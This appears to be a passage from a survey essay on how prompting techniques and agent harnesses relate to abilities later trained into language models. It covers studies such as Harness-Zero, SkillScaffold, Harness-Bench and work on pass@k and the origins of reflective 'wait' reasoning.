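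The model also has to succeed sometimes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, calculate how much this matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will include both successes and failures about 8% of the time. That figure is 99% when the success rate is 50%, and 34% when it is 95%. A prompt that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% therefore makes the model about thirteen times as likely to learn anything from the problem.

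Training with a bad prompt can make a model worse, however. Zhang and colleagues had a teacher model study a smaller model's attempts, write hints into its training prompts and revise them as it improved. When tested without hints, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld, the simulated household from earlier sections, was 7.2 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without them. When the researchers used a fixed set of published hints instead, its success rate was 8.1 points lower than that of the model trained without hints.

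Developers also need an easy way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Software can compare a maths answer with a known one using very little computation, so DeepSeek could score millions of R1-Zero's attempts. For proofs, DeepSeek had to train a verifier first, which took mathematicians' time. Nobody can yet score the thirty-year forecasts Ought had in mind, which helps explain why developers found step-by-step maths so much easier to train in than careful judgement about policy. Easy but unreliable checks cause other problems. One model that was rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give the same answer to every question.

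### Removing the harness after training

Harness-Zero, by Ye and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether a model can absorb a whole specialised harness. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in a minimal harness whose only tool was the command line. They then used another model to develop a better harness for each of three kinds of work. That model looked at failures on training tasks and added tools, written guidance, stored notes and rules that block bad actions.

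They then went back to the minimal harness to collect training data. A second agent, running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected the small model's steps using guidance from the better harness. After fine-tuning the small model on a few hundred corrected runs for each kind of work, they removed both the corrector and the specialised harness.

The spreadsheet tasks involved editing real workbooks, the app tasks used simulated everyday applications, and the chemistry tasks required identifying ingredients that could produce a given molecule. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

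| Model and harness | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| One trained model per kind of work, minimal harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| One trained model for all three, minimal harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

On average, training raised scores slightly more than the harness it replaced. That result comes from three separately trained models, while the single model trained on everything kept about two thirds of the harness's benefit. The trained models had also practised on hundreds of similar tasks, whereas the untrained model had only the harness, so a higher score doesn't mean that they had learned everything in the harness. The tests were also small, so the five-point lead on spreadsheets is a difference of five tasks out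 of a hundred.

The model's behavior is better evidence that it absorbed the harness. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it, and picked out tasks where the untrained model showed the habit only with the specialized harness. On those tasks, the trained models showed the habits without the harness 82% of the time on average. They always inspected the workbook first, but on the app tasks they fetched every page of a long list in only 21 of 53 cases.

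Training replaced less of the harness's benefit in chemistry than in the other domains. Besides advice on how to work, the chemistry harness contained knowledge about reactions and code for proposing and checking candidates. The trained model learned to check its candidates by calling a chemistry program, but it didn't learn enough chemistry to propose candidates as good as those produced with the harness.

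The small model might have improved simply by learning from the stronger corrector's better answers, so the researchers tested this on the chemistry tasks. Fine-tuning on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the small model at 12%, where it had started. It scored 11% when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected its steps without guidance from the harness, 15% when the corrector had the right answers instead of the guidance, and 30% when the corrector had the guidance. Training the small model to copy GPT-5.6 Sol's runs from the specialised harness lowered its score to 3%, because it kept calling tools it no longer had.

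Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, removed temporary help from reinforcement learning instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model like this:

1. The model attempts a task four times without help.
2. It reads these attempts and their results, and writes four possible hints.
3. Software calculates how each hint would change the probability of the recorded attempts. A good hint makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely.
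4. The model makes four more attempts, with the best hint if its score is positive and with no hint otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the model using all eight attempts.

The model completed 94.8% of ALFWorld games when tested without hints, compared with 85.6% after GRPO alone. The best rival method that kept its hints at test time reached 91.8%. Hints raised success by 21 points on tasks where all four unaided attempts had failed, and lowered it slightly where all four had succeeded. When the researchers always used the top-ranked hint, even if its score was negative, the final model did no better than with GRPO alone.

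The untrained model completed 35.6% of the games with a ReAct prompt, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the total improvement. A model that learned to write hints but never used them completed 90.3%, so practice with the hints added the remaining 4.5 points. This modest benefit lasted after the hints were removed, which doesn't always happen. A rival method, Evolving-RL, scored 41.8% on the simulated shop WebShop with its hints and 27.7% without them.

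### A search that a small model couldn't absorb

Gai and colleagues tried to train a harness into the same model that had been running inside it, and reached a limit. They used Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths, with its built-in reasoning turned off. Their harness arranged calls in a tree. In the largest version, the model made 64 separate attempts at a problem, read them four at a time to write 16 new solutions, then combined those into four, and those into one. These 85 calls raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%.

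Researchers kept the harness's runs that ended in a right answer, joined each one into a single text, and fine-tuned the same model to write the whole text in one go. With small trees, the fine-tuned model recovered most of the harness's benefit. With larger trees, the harness kept improving but the fine-tuned model stopped near 36%, and it did very badly when trained on trees three levels deep. Adjusting more of the weights made little difference. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same texts did better than the harness around the smaller model, but the larger model was probably better at maths to begin with, so this doesn't prove that it learned to do what the harness did.

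Gai and colleagues found the same pattern with tiny models trained from scratch to match brackets and solve a box-pushing puzzle. The student performed worse than a harness around a model of the same size, even with more traces, longer training or different ways of writing the traces, but larger students caught up. At least on inputs like its training data, a same-sized student could learn a simpler harness, which deleted a fixed number of tokens whenever a checker found an error.

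One argument is that a harness can carry out a computation that the model inside it cannot, even if the model can do every step. An example is determining whether a driver can get from town $s$ to town $t$ on a map of one-way roads between $N$ towns.

With a harness, the model only has to answer whether a road runs directly from one town to another, which takes one lookup in the map. The harness keeps a list of the towns reached so far, queries the model about the roads out of each one, and adds any new towns to the list. It stops when it reaches $t$ or has checked every town on the list. This takes at most $N^2$ queries.

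Without a harness, the model has to answer the whole question itself. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A route may consist of thousands of roads, but the model has the same number of layers for a large map as for a small one.

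That is only an intuition, because a layer might use a shortcut to follow several roads at once. The proof compares the model to a circuit. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a model with fixed depth and reasonable size can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. Finding routes is one of the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, which covers problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in $\mathsf{NL}$ lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer the question correctly for every map.

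A short chain of thought doesn't change this. Suppose a model has $k$ different tokens and writes $c \log_2 n$ of them about an input of length $n$. The number of texts it could write is

$$k^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 k}.$$

The number of possible texts grows only as a fixed power of $n$, so a circuit of reasonable size can check every one in parallel. The chain of thought therefore adds no ability that the circuit didn't already have.

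With a long chain of thought, there are far too many possible texts for a circuit to check this way. The model can also do the harness's job in writing:

> From *s* I can reach A and B. From A I can reach D. From B I can't reach anywhere new. From D I can reach *t*, so there is a route.

A model that writes more can do more steps in sequence. Gai and colleagues tested this with arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to work out. A model trained to write only the first few steps did far worse than the same model in a harness, while one trained to write 19 or 20 steps did just as well without the harness.

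The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training such a search into a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens, as long as the search fits in its context. It applies to the hardest inputs as they grow in size, not to particular competition problems. It also can't directly explain the 36% result, because that student was trained to write out the whole tree rather than a short chain of thought. More likely, the model was too small to stay on track over such a long text.

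### Why one harness was absorbed and the other wasn't

The Harness-Zero harnesses mostly taught the model better working habits, such as checking a file after saving it, which adds one or two steps to a run. The trained model still worked in a loop, with a new call after every command and real results to read. In the branching experiment, by contrast, the student had to replace the harness's 84 extra calls in one pass with no feedback.

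The two experiments also used different teachers. Ye and colleagues had a stronger model correct the student's own steps, so the student saw how to recover from its own mistakes. Gai and colleagues had the student copy complete runs by a model no better than itself. Ye and colleagues also tried copying complete runs from their specialised harness, and that didn't work either. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, but the chemistry tasks suggest that the content of the harness matters. The teacher was the same for chemistry as for the other two kinds of work, but the model still fell short where the harness had supplied more than habits.

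While the students in these experiments could still write out their work, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study models that learn to work without writing out the steps. They use "internalization" to mean changing a network's weights so that it carries out a many-step procedure in far fewer steps. This requires more of the model than most of the training described in earlier sections, which kept the written steps.

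In one experiment, a model reads a list of numbers and keeps a running total that starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. At first it trains on texts that show the total after every number. The researchers then remove these intermediate totals one at a time, until the model has to give the final total immediately. Models often managed this for lists of 25 numbers, but the more steps they internalized, the worse they did on lists with an unusual mix of numbers. They had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for the lists they trained on.

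Written steps can be worth learning even if training later removes them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that must determine whether a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning this task from answers alone is computationally hard, but the network can learn it from written steps and keep the ability as training removes the steps.

### How much harnesses matter now

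If models have learned to do so much of what harnesses did, the choice of harness should matter less for better models. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this most broadly in *Harness-Bench*, running ten models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 274 office and software tasks. (Yilun Yao, the lead author, is not the Shunyu Yao who led the work on ReAct.) A task might be to update a set of records and write a report that agreed with them. Software checked each part of the finished work and gave partial credit.

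No harness was best for every model. For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in one harness and 65.1 in another. Models with higher scores generally varied less, but the share of tasks completed perfectly by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, still varied by 9 points between harnesses.

Each model attempted each task once per harness, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that few researchers in the field have checked whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. It also cites a 23.8-point gap between harnesses from an earlier version of Harness-Bench, but that figure is for a pool of models, not a single one. The connection between harness and benchmark can also matter a great deal. In another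 study the paper cites, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found no benefit from specialised harnesses in its own tests. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two harnesses with two general-purpose METR scaffolds. One was a simple ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has the model suggest several possible actions before each step, rates them and carries out the best. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each combination of model and scaffold could complete with a 50% success rate.

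METR resampled its results many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, which is almost a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR points out that people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests had no user. In some runs, GPT-5 still finished by offering further help.

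Opus 4.5 did benefit from Claude Code on a different test. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), it scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. So Claude Code can help a lot or not at all, depending on the tasks and on the scaffold it replaces.

The largest recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact the history when it gets long.

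GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one. When set to reason very little, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which used the adapted harness. It scored 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

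OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

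OpenAI trains its models with both features on, so part of the gap comes from testing a model in conditions it wasn't trained for. Training made the harness more important in this respect, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning needs software that preserves that reasoning. But the models have also improved greatly without these features. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and within a few months its successors scored above 60% in the standard harness.

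Training with multiple harnesses doesn't fully remove a model's dependence on its harness. *Harness-S* (2026) used several different harnesses to help a 4-billion-parameter model with tasks it had failed in its ordinary harness, then tested it in the ordinary one and in two it hadn't trained with. The model outperformed models trained in other ways in all three, but it scored lower in the two unfamiliar harnesses than in the ordinary one.

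### Functions that training doesn't remove

Some parts of a harness make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a reminder to check the file, a rule that stops an agent from repeating itself, or a prompt listing what to put in a summary. These become less useful as models learn to behave this way unprompted.

Even among small models, a specialized harness can help a larger model less than a smaller one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The smallest model completed 66% of the tasks with a harness built for small models and 17% with a simpler one. The largest completed 97% and 89%. However, the gap between the best and worst of the five harnesses showed no clear trend as model size increased.

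Other scaffolding provides things a model needs however capable it is, and access to data is the clearest example. Training on last year's text can't give a model this morning's warehouse inventory or the contents of a private file. Training can make the model better at looking for such information, but somebody still has to connect it to the source.

How a harness supplies information can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness that included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The choice of harness made no measurable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so better training might close this gap. The bank would still have to supply the rules. It could train them into a model, but it would have to retrain the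 model whenever they changed, and confirming which version the model was following would be harder.

Permissions stay outside for a different reason. A model can learn to ask before it deletes something, but this only makes deletion without asking less likely. One software rule in Harness-Zero protected spreadsheet cells that already had something in them. After training, the model protected such cells without the harness in 24 of the 26 test cases where it had previously needed it. That might be good enough for a spreadsheet, but few companies would accept it for a limit on payments. Software can reject every payment over the limit, whatever the model writes. The company also has to set the limit and decide whose account the model may use, and a more capable model doesn't gain the right to make those decisions.

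The goal of a task also has to come from outside the model's weights. A well-trained model can fill in many details that a user leaves out, such as the usual format of a report. But training can't determine whether a particular user wants the report to persuade investors or to warn them, because two users with identical files could want opposite things. Someone has to state the goal or give the model access to messages or records that make it clear.

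Software also has to run programs, save files and restore an earlier copy when something goes wrong. A model can learn to write good tests for its code, but a test is useful because a computer runs the code and the result doesn't depend on what the model expected. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that effective coding harnesses rely heavily on such results, retrying or undoing changes when tests fail.

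Compaction, parallel attempts and separate reviews are harder to classify. They partly make up for limits that developers keep raising, such as the length of the context window. But some of their advantages remain when the model improves. A reviewer that hasn't seen the writer's reasoning can't be misled by it, and ten attempts running at once finish sooner than ten in a row. Ye and colleagues similarly found that some functions, including context management, are hard to express as corrections to a model's replies. They expect to still need a harness as their method improves, though a minimal one should be enough.

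## Did the prompting work cause the trained abilities?

Developers have trained models to do much of what once required prompts and scaffolds. This doesn't show that the prompting work led to the training, and for both step-by-step reasoning and tool use, some of the training came before it. If the prompting work mattered, it must have reached the developers or their training data, and the developers must have had no easy substitute for it.

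### How prompting work reached training

Published papers on prompting gave developers a goal for training. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* cites the chain-of-thought prompting papers and credits the technique with substantially improving results on complex tasks. It then identifies the technique's dependence on human-written reasoning as a problem that reinforcement learning could solve. OpenAI describes o1's training as teaching the model to think productively "using its chain of thought". Outside the company, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick.

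These passages show that the developers knew about the prompting work, but people also cite papers that didn't change their plans. The evidence of influence is stronger for STaR, which came out about two months after Wei and colleagues' paper and reused that paper's worked examples.

Some researchers who wrote the prompting papers also moved to companies that trained these abilities into models. Jason Wei, who led the chain-of-thought paper at Google, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1. Shunyu Yao, who led the work on ReAct, joined OpenAI too. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, lists Yao as a core contributor to OpenAI's deep research.

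OpenAI clearly wanted these researchers, but it may not have needed them to start. Cobbe and colleagues were already at OpenAI when they trained GPT-3 on written solutions in 2021. The large developers also influenced the prompting work, much of which was never separate from them. In the interview *Language Agents*, Yao recalls getting into language models only when starting a PhD under Karthik Narasimhan, who had been the second author of OpenAI's GPT-1 paper while a visiting scientist there. Yao and colleagues announced ReAct on Google's research blog in November 2022, when Yao was a student researcher at Google.

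Prompting work contributes to trained abilities most directly through training data, because text produced with a prompt or harness is used to train the next model. Earlier sections described several cases, including the prompted reasoning in R1's training data and FireAct's runs from GPT-4. Harness traces are especially useful because they include real results. A coding trace may contain a failed test, the model's change to the program and the same test passing, which shows both how to recover from a mistake and that the recovery worked. A better harness produces better traces during ordinary use. The person who built the harness may have no say in how those traces are used, since the company hosting the model receives every prompt and reply, and its terms determine whether it may train on them.

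Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Inherited, Not Invented* how strongly such data can affect a model. They traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
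|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

A base model has had only general training on text, before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for use as an assistant. Models nearly always started using the word after fine-tuning on traces, but almost never after reinforcement learning alone.

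Reasoning can also reach a model by accident, when people post an earlier model's answers online and a developer later collects those pages. How much this matters is unclear, even for DeepSeek's base model, whose web data contained many such answers. All four base models that Kou and colleagues tested from the recent Qwen3.5 family use "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, while the older Qwen2.5 models almost never did. The web may have changed between the two, or the developers may have added reasoning traces on purpose. Deliberate addition fits better for OLMo-3, an open model whose makers released every stage. Its rate was 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after general pretraining and rose to 4.03 after a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces.

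Step-by-step reasoning in general did not depend on this accidental route. GPT-3 could reason in steps when prompted, even though its training text was written by 2019, before anyone had published a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Chain of thought before the papers

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, reports that people independently discovered chain of thought several times within two months of GPT-3's release in June 2020. That was about a year and a half before Wei and colleagues' paper. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI then, adds that people there had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. The post gives no names or documents, so outsiders can't check what was said inside the company.

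Christiano had also proposed the next step much earlier. A footnote cites a 2016 plan in which models trained on human feedback would solve harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting up tasks.

Christiano says little came of this in 2020 because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't work very well yet. If that is right, the idea needed better models, and somebody would have picked it up once they arrived. Wei and colleagues' finding that reasoning examples helped large models but not small ones supports this.

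The idea was already available, but people ignored it until a paper by Wei and colleagues measured it on standard benchmarks. That paper had both better models and a careful comparison, so it is hard to say which of these made the technique spread. Others discovered the prompt independently, so it would have been found without the paper, but developers might not have taken it seriously as soon.

Tool loops have a similar history. According to Christiano, people independently developed and explored tools like LangChain and AutoGPT several times, and the tools became popular before they really worked. One commenter on the 2023 post expected OpenAI to rely mainly on reinforcement learning if it wanted good agents, and to use much less detailed scaffolds than hobbyists did.

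### Did R1-Zero learn to check its work from nothing?

R1-Zero seems to be stronger evidence that the prompts were unnecessary, because its reinforcement learning included no examples of checking or backtracking. But its base model may already have had these habits.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the Liu group behind SkillCore) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, on 500 competition maths questions using R1-Zero's prompt template. They searched its answers for signs of reflection, using both keywords and a language model, and found a fair amount. In one answer, V3-Base wrote "Aha!" when it saw a useful identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction suggests the model learned this from people's informal writing rather than from a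 chat model's tidy answers.

Reflection was more common in R1-Zero, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also offer a duller explanation for some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. In the version of GRPO they analyse, training divides each attempt's $A_i$ by its length in tokens, $|o_i|$, so the push on each token is proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

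Suppose two wrong attempts both have an $A_i$ of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000. Dividing by length gives each token in the long attempt a quarter of the penalty given to each token in the short one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and a model that often fails can learn to write more without reasoning any better. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

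"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks without any template, but 0.0% with R1-Zero's template, which it had not been trained on. If reinforcement learning starts from that template, much of the apparent gain between the before and after scores may just be the model recovering what it could already do.

Other researchers also found reflection in base models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,", at several points during their general training. The models could then identify and correct the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found unprompted reflection in a small Qwen base model, though it was far less frequent than in a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

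The 18 runs in the top row of the table above test the "aha moment" most directly. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised these models' accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of them still almost never wrote "wait", and they didn't replace it with similar phrases such as "hold on" or "let me check". A model can therefore improve greatly through this training without the habit that made R1-Zero famous. The remaining model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, used "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after training. Its base model may already have been trained on reasoning traces.

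Reinforcement learning changed the habit of writing "wait" in models that already had it. In one OLMo-3 model, it raised the rate from about 5 to more than 12 per 1,000 tokens. To test whether the word was still linked to errors, Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After errors, the rate rose from 47.1% before training to 73.7% afterwards, while after correct steps it rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. The model had become better at responding to mistakes, but also more likely to write "wait" when there was none.

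The training can also remove the habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen maths model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model no longer used the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

R1-Zero's checking therefore probably began as a habit in its base model that reinforcement learning made more common and more useful. This is an inference, because Kou and colleagues studied models of at most 32 billion parameters and did not trace DeepSeek's models. They also measured checking by counting words, so they could have missed checks that a model did not announce. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the sources of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning data are unknown.

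### Giving a model the habits it lacks

If these habits matter, a model without them should improve less from the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, the number game used in Stream of Search.

Researchers trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, using identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but from the beginning Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set smaller goals and worked backwards from the target. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer, and it began to check results and abandon failing approaches even more often. Llama rarely did either throughout training. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

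Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama briefly on examples before its reinforcement learning. They made the examples by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play Countdown in particular ways, such as with plenty of backtracking. After this, Llama improved about as much as Qwen, even when all the examples ended in a wrong answer. Examples with meaningless placeholder tokens in place of reasoning of the same length gave no benefit, and Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%. So Llama improved because the examples showed it how to search.

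Reinforcement learning had not produced the habits in Llama, but training on a small amount of text from a prompted model did. This is evidence that such text can cause a trained ability, at least in a small model playing one game.

The researchers also taught Llama the habits through general training. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that checking and backtracking were uncommon even there. They then selected documents that contained such reasoning, had a Qwen model rewrite each one as a question, thoughts and an answer, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again caught up with Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with little checking or backtracking, did not. People wrote the original documents, so human writing can supply the habits Llama lacked if a developer selects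 enough text that contains them.

Llama models don't always need such examples. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, that checks its work, corrects itself and backtracks. But this model was larger and had already been trained as an assistant, and its reward also depended on length. The evidence is three selected examples, which can show that the behavior occurred but not how often.

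### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

The same question arises for problem solving as a whole. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and solves it every time after reinforcement learning, the training may have taught it something new or made it more likely to do what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

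$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The choice of $k$, the number of attempts per problem, can change which model scores higher, as an invented example shows. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only A.

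Yue and colleagues found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

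Some of the base model's right answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. On 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems, at least one right answer came with valid reasoning, and the same was true of five of six clear cases from AIME. On coding problems, the model's programs had to pass tests, which guessing could hardly achieve.

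A Qwen maths model distilled from R1's reasoning, by contrast, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, did not take models beyond what the base model could already do, while training on a stronger model's traces added new abilities. If so, traces produced with prompts and harnesses can give a model abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not, provided they come from a more capable system.

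The trained models in this comparison were small and had much less reinforcement learning than R1-Zero. The test also sets a generous standard for what a base model "can" do, because a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a split among later researchers over whether this training amplifies old abilities or creates new ones. Those who see new abilities often point to composition, where a model combines skills it has only used separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

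Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown. They treated each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After training, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with and tree shapes it had not seen. It learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before long chains in which each result feeds into the next. They argue that pass@k misses this kind of learning because it counts solved problems without showing how the parts of each solution fit together.

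*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two together, then tested them on problems made by joining three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Because these are average scores per attempt, the training may have only made the models more reliable at something they could already do occasionally.

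*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less favourable result from a similar test. Reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems with three to five parts if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without them, the model did not improve at all, although it could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

Qu argues that the answer depends on the base model, particularly on whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the problem would count as solvable under Yue and colleagues' measure, given enough attempts. But a group of 16 attempts would contain a success only about 0.16% of the time, so GRPO would almost never have a success to reinforce. In tests on three small models, Qu found that some could carry out every step reliably but still learned nothing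 from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the steps. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to start the learning.

Developers can also change the training itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a suitable curriculum of problems can take a model beyond the limits of its base model, which standard training did not do. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models raised scores both with one attempt and with many (large $k$). The limit Yue and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every training method.

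Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes to learn from. Prompting a model to write examples was one convenient way to get them, but they can also come from a strong base model, a well-chosen set of easier problems, or examples written by people.

### How much earlier did the abilities arrive?

Judging by the dates, published prompting work probably brought trained step-by-step reasoning forward by months rather than years, if at all. By the end of 2021, people had independently found the step-by-step prompt, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on written solutions. Wei and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2022, and STaR turned the prompt into a training method within about two months, but OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024. For most of that time, developers had the idea but still needed stronger base models, suitable problems and a way to run reinforcement learning at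 scale. In 2022, for example, STaR's training loop barely worked on GSM8K.

The papers may have had a larger effect. The prompt had attracted little attention for a year and a half before the papers measured it, and it might have remained little known without them. The papers also drew many researchers to the subject, some of whom later worked on the trained models. The effect of prompts on particular models is much clearer, since R1 would have written differently without its prompted examples. But DeepSeek could have written those prompts even if no one had published similar ones.

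An early gain may also shrink over time. Christiano guessed in 2023 that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day, about half a day would be lost later, because the early work would use up easy improvements that others would have made anyway. He considered any loss from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

No study has measured how the prompting work affected when the trained abilities appeared, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Better models, more money and the prompting papers all arrived in the same few years, and companies rarely publish their reasons for starting a project. Experiments like Gandhi and colleagues' can show which examples a model needs. Researchers could also train a large model only on text from before 2020 and then repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. If the model learned to check its work, that would show it didn't need published reasoning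 from earlier models. It would not show when OpenAI or DeepSeek would have thought to try this training without the prompting work.

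## Is interface work capability research at one remove?

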